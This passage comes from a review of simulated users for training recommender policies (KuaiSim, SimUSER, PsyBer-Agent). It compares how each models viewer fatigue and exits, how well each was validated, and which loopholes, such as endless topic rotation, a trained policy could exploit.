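In the published algorithm, r is the reward from the last list before the exit. A policy trained only to bring users back sooner could therefore save its best videos for the end of the session. The personal term might partly prevent this, since it depends on the history.

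Zhao and colleagues validated KuaiSim's click predictions. The simulator scored a clicked video above an unclicked one 72 percent of the time, compared with 67 to 69 percent for four other simulators that they rebuilt on the same data. They report no comparison between simulated and real exits. Their data would make such a comparison difficult because they treat each day's viewing as a single session, so someone who opened the app at breakfast, lunch and bedtime would count as having left once.

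### SimUSER: fatigue in words

In *SimUSER*, Bougie and Watanabe (2025) use a language model, GPT-4o-mini, as an agent to simulate each of 1,000 users. They infer each user's persona, including age, occupation and personality, from past ratings, and give the agent a memory of what it has watched and liked. The recommender shows four items per page. The agent chooses what to watch, rates it, and then states its satisfaction, fatigue and emotion before deciding whether to exit, change page or open an item.

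A further prompt makes the agent question its choice, for instance by considering whether tiredness makes the action less appealing. The researchers added this step partly to prevent premature exits. They didn't specify in the prompts how much a run of similar films should tire the user, and they didn't fit fatigue to data, so any link between repetition and stated fatigue comes from what the language model learned in training.

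The quality of the recommendations only weakly affects when the agents leave. With random recommendations, the agents watched 30 percent of the films they were shown and left on page 2.85 on average. With the best recommender, they watched 56 percent and left on page 3.29 on average.

One experiment varied repetition by showing 50 agents only action and horror films for up to 50 pages and having them rate a random selection of films along the way. Their ratings for action and horror tended to rise, especially after 20 pages, while their ratings for very different genres tended to fall. Bougie and Watanabe interpret this as the exposure effect, in which people come to prefer what they see often, but note that this needs further validation.

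This result is a warning for studies of boredom, because a policy rewarded with these ratings would gain by repeating the same genres. The agent's memory may explain the rise, since a long record of horror films looks like the record of someone who loves horror. The ratings don't rule out short-term boredom, though. The researchers report no fatigue levels or exits from this experiment, so we can't tell whether the agents were also getting tired.

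Two of the paper's tests bear on whether the exits are realistic. In the first, GPT-4o rated how human the agents' behaviour seemed on a five-point scale. SimUSER scored 4.41 on film recommendations, and an earlier simulator, Agent4Rec, scored 3.04, partly because its agents tended to leave early. These ratings come from another language model, which may make the same mistakes as SimUSER about when people get tired.

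The second test is much stronger. It used results from 55 live experiments on food recommendations, each comparing variants of a recommender by the average number of pages people visited. That number depends directly on when people leave, so the test provides evidence about exits. SimUSER's estimates had a higher rank correlation with the real results than those of two earlier simulators. But a rank correlation checks only the order of the variants, and agents that left after 3 pages could produce the same order as people who left after 30. The result also doesn't show that the agents left for the right reasons, since the variants may have differed more in quality than in repetition.

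### PsyBer-Agent: fatigue by formula

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PsyBer-Agent*, replace stated fatigue with a number. Their user has a "cognitive reserve", C, which stays between 0 and 1 and changes after each item:

new C = C + 0.35 × (A − F)

A = (novelty + mismatch)/2

F = (load + saturation)/2

where

- A is the item's attractiveness and F is the fatigue it causes.
- Novelty is 1 minus the item's similarity to the most similar item in memory.
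- Mismatch is how far the item is from the user's tastes.
- Load is the complexity of the item, based on features such as the length of its text.
- Saturation is the item's average similarity to the most recent items.

Two other states track emotional satisfaction and how well the items fit the user's self-image. The researchers set all these formulas by hand and chose 0.35 after a sensitivity analysis. They used the logs to train only the policy that picks the simulated user's actions. To connect the policy to the formulas, they replayed logged clicks through the formulas and treated the resulting states as a reference.

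Rotating topics can satisfy a fixed quit rule but still fail under graded fatigue of this kind, though only in some cases. Suppose mismatch and load cancel out, different topics have nothing in common, and saturation depends on the last five videos. The table shows how quickly a full reserve runs out once the user has seen every topic.

| Similarity of videos within a topic | One topic | Five topics in rotation |
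|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (identical) | 6 rounds | 29 rounds |
| 0.8 | 10 rounds | never |

When videos on the same topic are identical, novelty is zero and saturation under rotation is 0.2, so the reserve falls by 0.035 per round. If they differ a little, with a similarity of 0.8, novelty rises to 0.2 and saturation falls to 0.16. The reserve then grows slightly, which brings back the loophole of repeating the same five-topic rotation forever.

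Another weakness of the formula is that videos the user doesn't care for help to restore the reserve, because mismatch makes an item more attractive. The researchers reason that unfamiliar content arouses curiosity. A policy that had to keep the reserve high could exploit this by mixing in irrelevant videos, although the other two states would usually get worse.

In PsyBer-Agent, the user can click on an item or skip to the next page, but can't leave, even with an empty reserve. When the language model chooses the action, its instructions treat the states as hints and forbid two skips in a row, so even an exhausted user has to keep clicking.

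Zhang and colleagues compared 500 people with 500 simulated users over ten rounds, with the same interface and the same recommendations. People clicked on 30.0 percent of items and simulated users on 29.6 percent. Removing the simulated users' memory lowered their rate to 27.8 percent, and removing their profiles as well lowered it to 25.0 percent. The overall click rates of people and the full simulation were close, but everyone completed ten rounds, so there were no exits to compare. An average over all rounds also can't show whether people's interest declined when the simulated reserve did.

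Agreement was much worse in a second test, on film-viewing logs. The simulated click rate differed from the logged rate by 41 percentage points, and the simulated users took the same action as the real ones 27.5 percent of the time. PsyBer-Agent was still the best of the five simulators.

The paper also reports that its simulated states match the reference states more closely than those of a simpler agent. Both sets of states come from the same formulas, so they could agree even if the formulas were wrong about people. The researchers acknowledge this and claim no psychological validity for the states. In another set of tests, removing the formulas increased the error in the click rate from 0.26 to 0.75. This suggests that the formulas help predict behaviour, but the comparison removed all three states at once, so it can't isolate the effect of fatigue.

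### Tests outside the simulator

A policy that does well with simulated users who get tired might still fail with real ones. The most direct check is to train the policy in the simulator and then test it on people. Policies trained in Virtual-Taobao passed such a test by raising revenue on the real site, but the simulated customers didn't respond to repetition.

Bougie and Watanabe come closest to running this check with simulated users who get fatigued. They used SimUSER to choose a recommender's settings and reported how the chosen version performed online.

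| How the researchers chose the settings | Average exit page | Share of items viewed | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 3.21 | 0.521 | 3.82 |
| Standard accuracy measure | 3.26 | 0.535 | 3.86 |
| SimUSER | 3.87 | 0.561 | 4.09 |

People viewed 21 percent more pages with the version SimUSER favoured than with the original, but only 2 percent more with the version chosen for accuracy. This is encouraging, but choosing a few settings gives a system far less opportunity to exploit a simulator than training a policy over millions of rounds. The paper gives no margins of error for this comparison or details of which settings changed. It also used the same dataset of past experiments, so the researchers may have chosen among variants that real users had already tried. The comparison didn't include a version of SimUSER without the fatigue step, so we can't tell whether fatigue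 contributed to the improvement.

Zhao and colleagues trained the same algorithm, DDPG, in KuaiSim and in their rebuilt versions of four other simulators. The policy trained in KuaiSim had the longest sessions, at 14.9 rounds, and the highest reward per round. Sessions lasted 14.5 rounds with the VirtualTaobao policy and 13.6 with the RecoGym policy. The researchers take this as evidence that KuaiSim is more realistic.

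That conclusion depends on where the policies were tested, which the paper doesn't make clear. If each policy was tested in its own simulator, a high score could mean that the simulated users were easy to please. If all five were tested on KuaiSim's users, the comparison did measure transfer between simulators, but it favored the policy trained in KuaiSim. The lengths and rewards of all five policies fit KuaiSim's inferred patience rule to within about 0.1 rounds, so they at least seem to have faced the same kind of exit.

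### Graded fatigue or a fixed limit

In the Kuaishou logs, people on average watched less of each video as similar ones accumulated but often kept going, which supports modelling fatigue as gradual. A simulator in which enjoyment declines this way can represent a user who is bored but hasn't left. It can also give a policy earlier feedback on repetition, because the reward falls from the first repeat.

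But under a gradual penalty, a policy will keep repeating a favourite category as long as the reduced reward is higher than the reward from the alternatives. The strength of the penalty therefore matters as much as its shape, and these simulators mostly leave that strength to the designer. In the RecLab example, the best policy changes when λ passes 0.5 in a short session or 1 in a long one. In PsyBer-Agent, it depends on how similar the software rates two dance videos.

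A simulator with more adjustable parts also makes it harder to see what a policy is exploiting. A reader can work out from the quit rule that rotating five categories will satisfy it. It is much harder to predict from the description of KuaiSim that a policy might show nearly everyone the same two or three dozen videos. Language-model users are even harder to inspect, because no formula links what they have seen to the fatigue they report.

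Graded fatigue is more realistic than a fixed limit, but it has little advantage until researchers measure how strongly repetition affects people and set the penalty to match. They could measure the effect on exits as the WatchLens experiment did, by recording when people leave under narrow and varied recommendations. They could also test SimUSER's agents under the same two conditions. If narrow recommendations made people leave sooner but made the agents stay, the agents' stated fatigue would be a poor guide for training a policy to avoid repetition.
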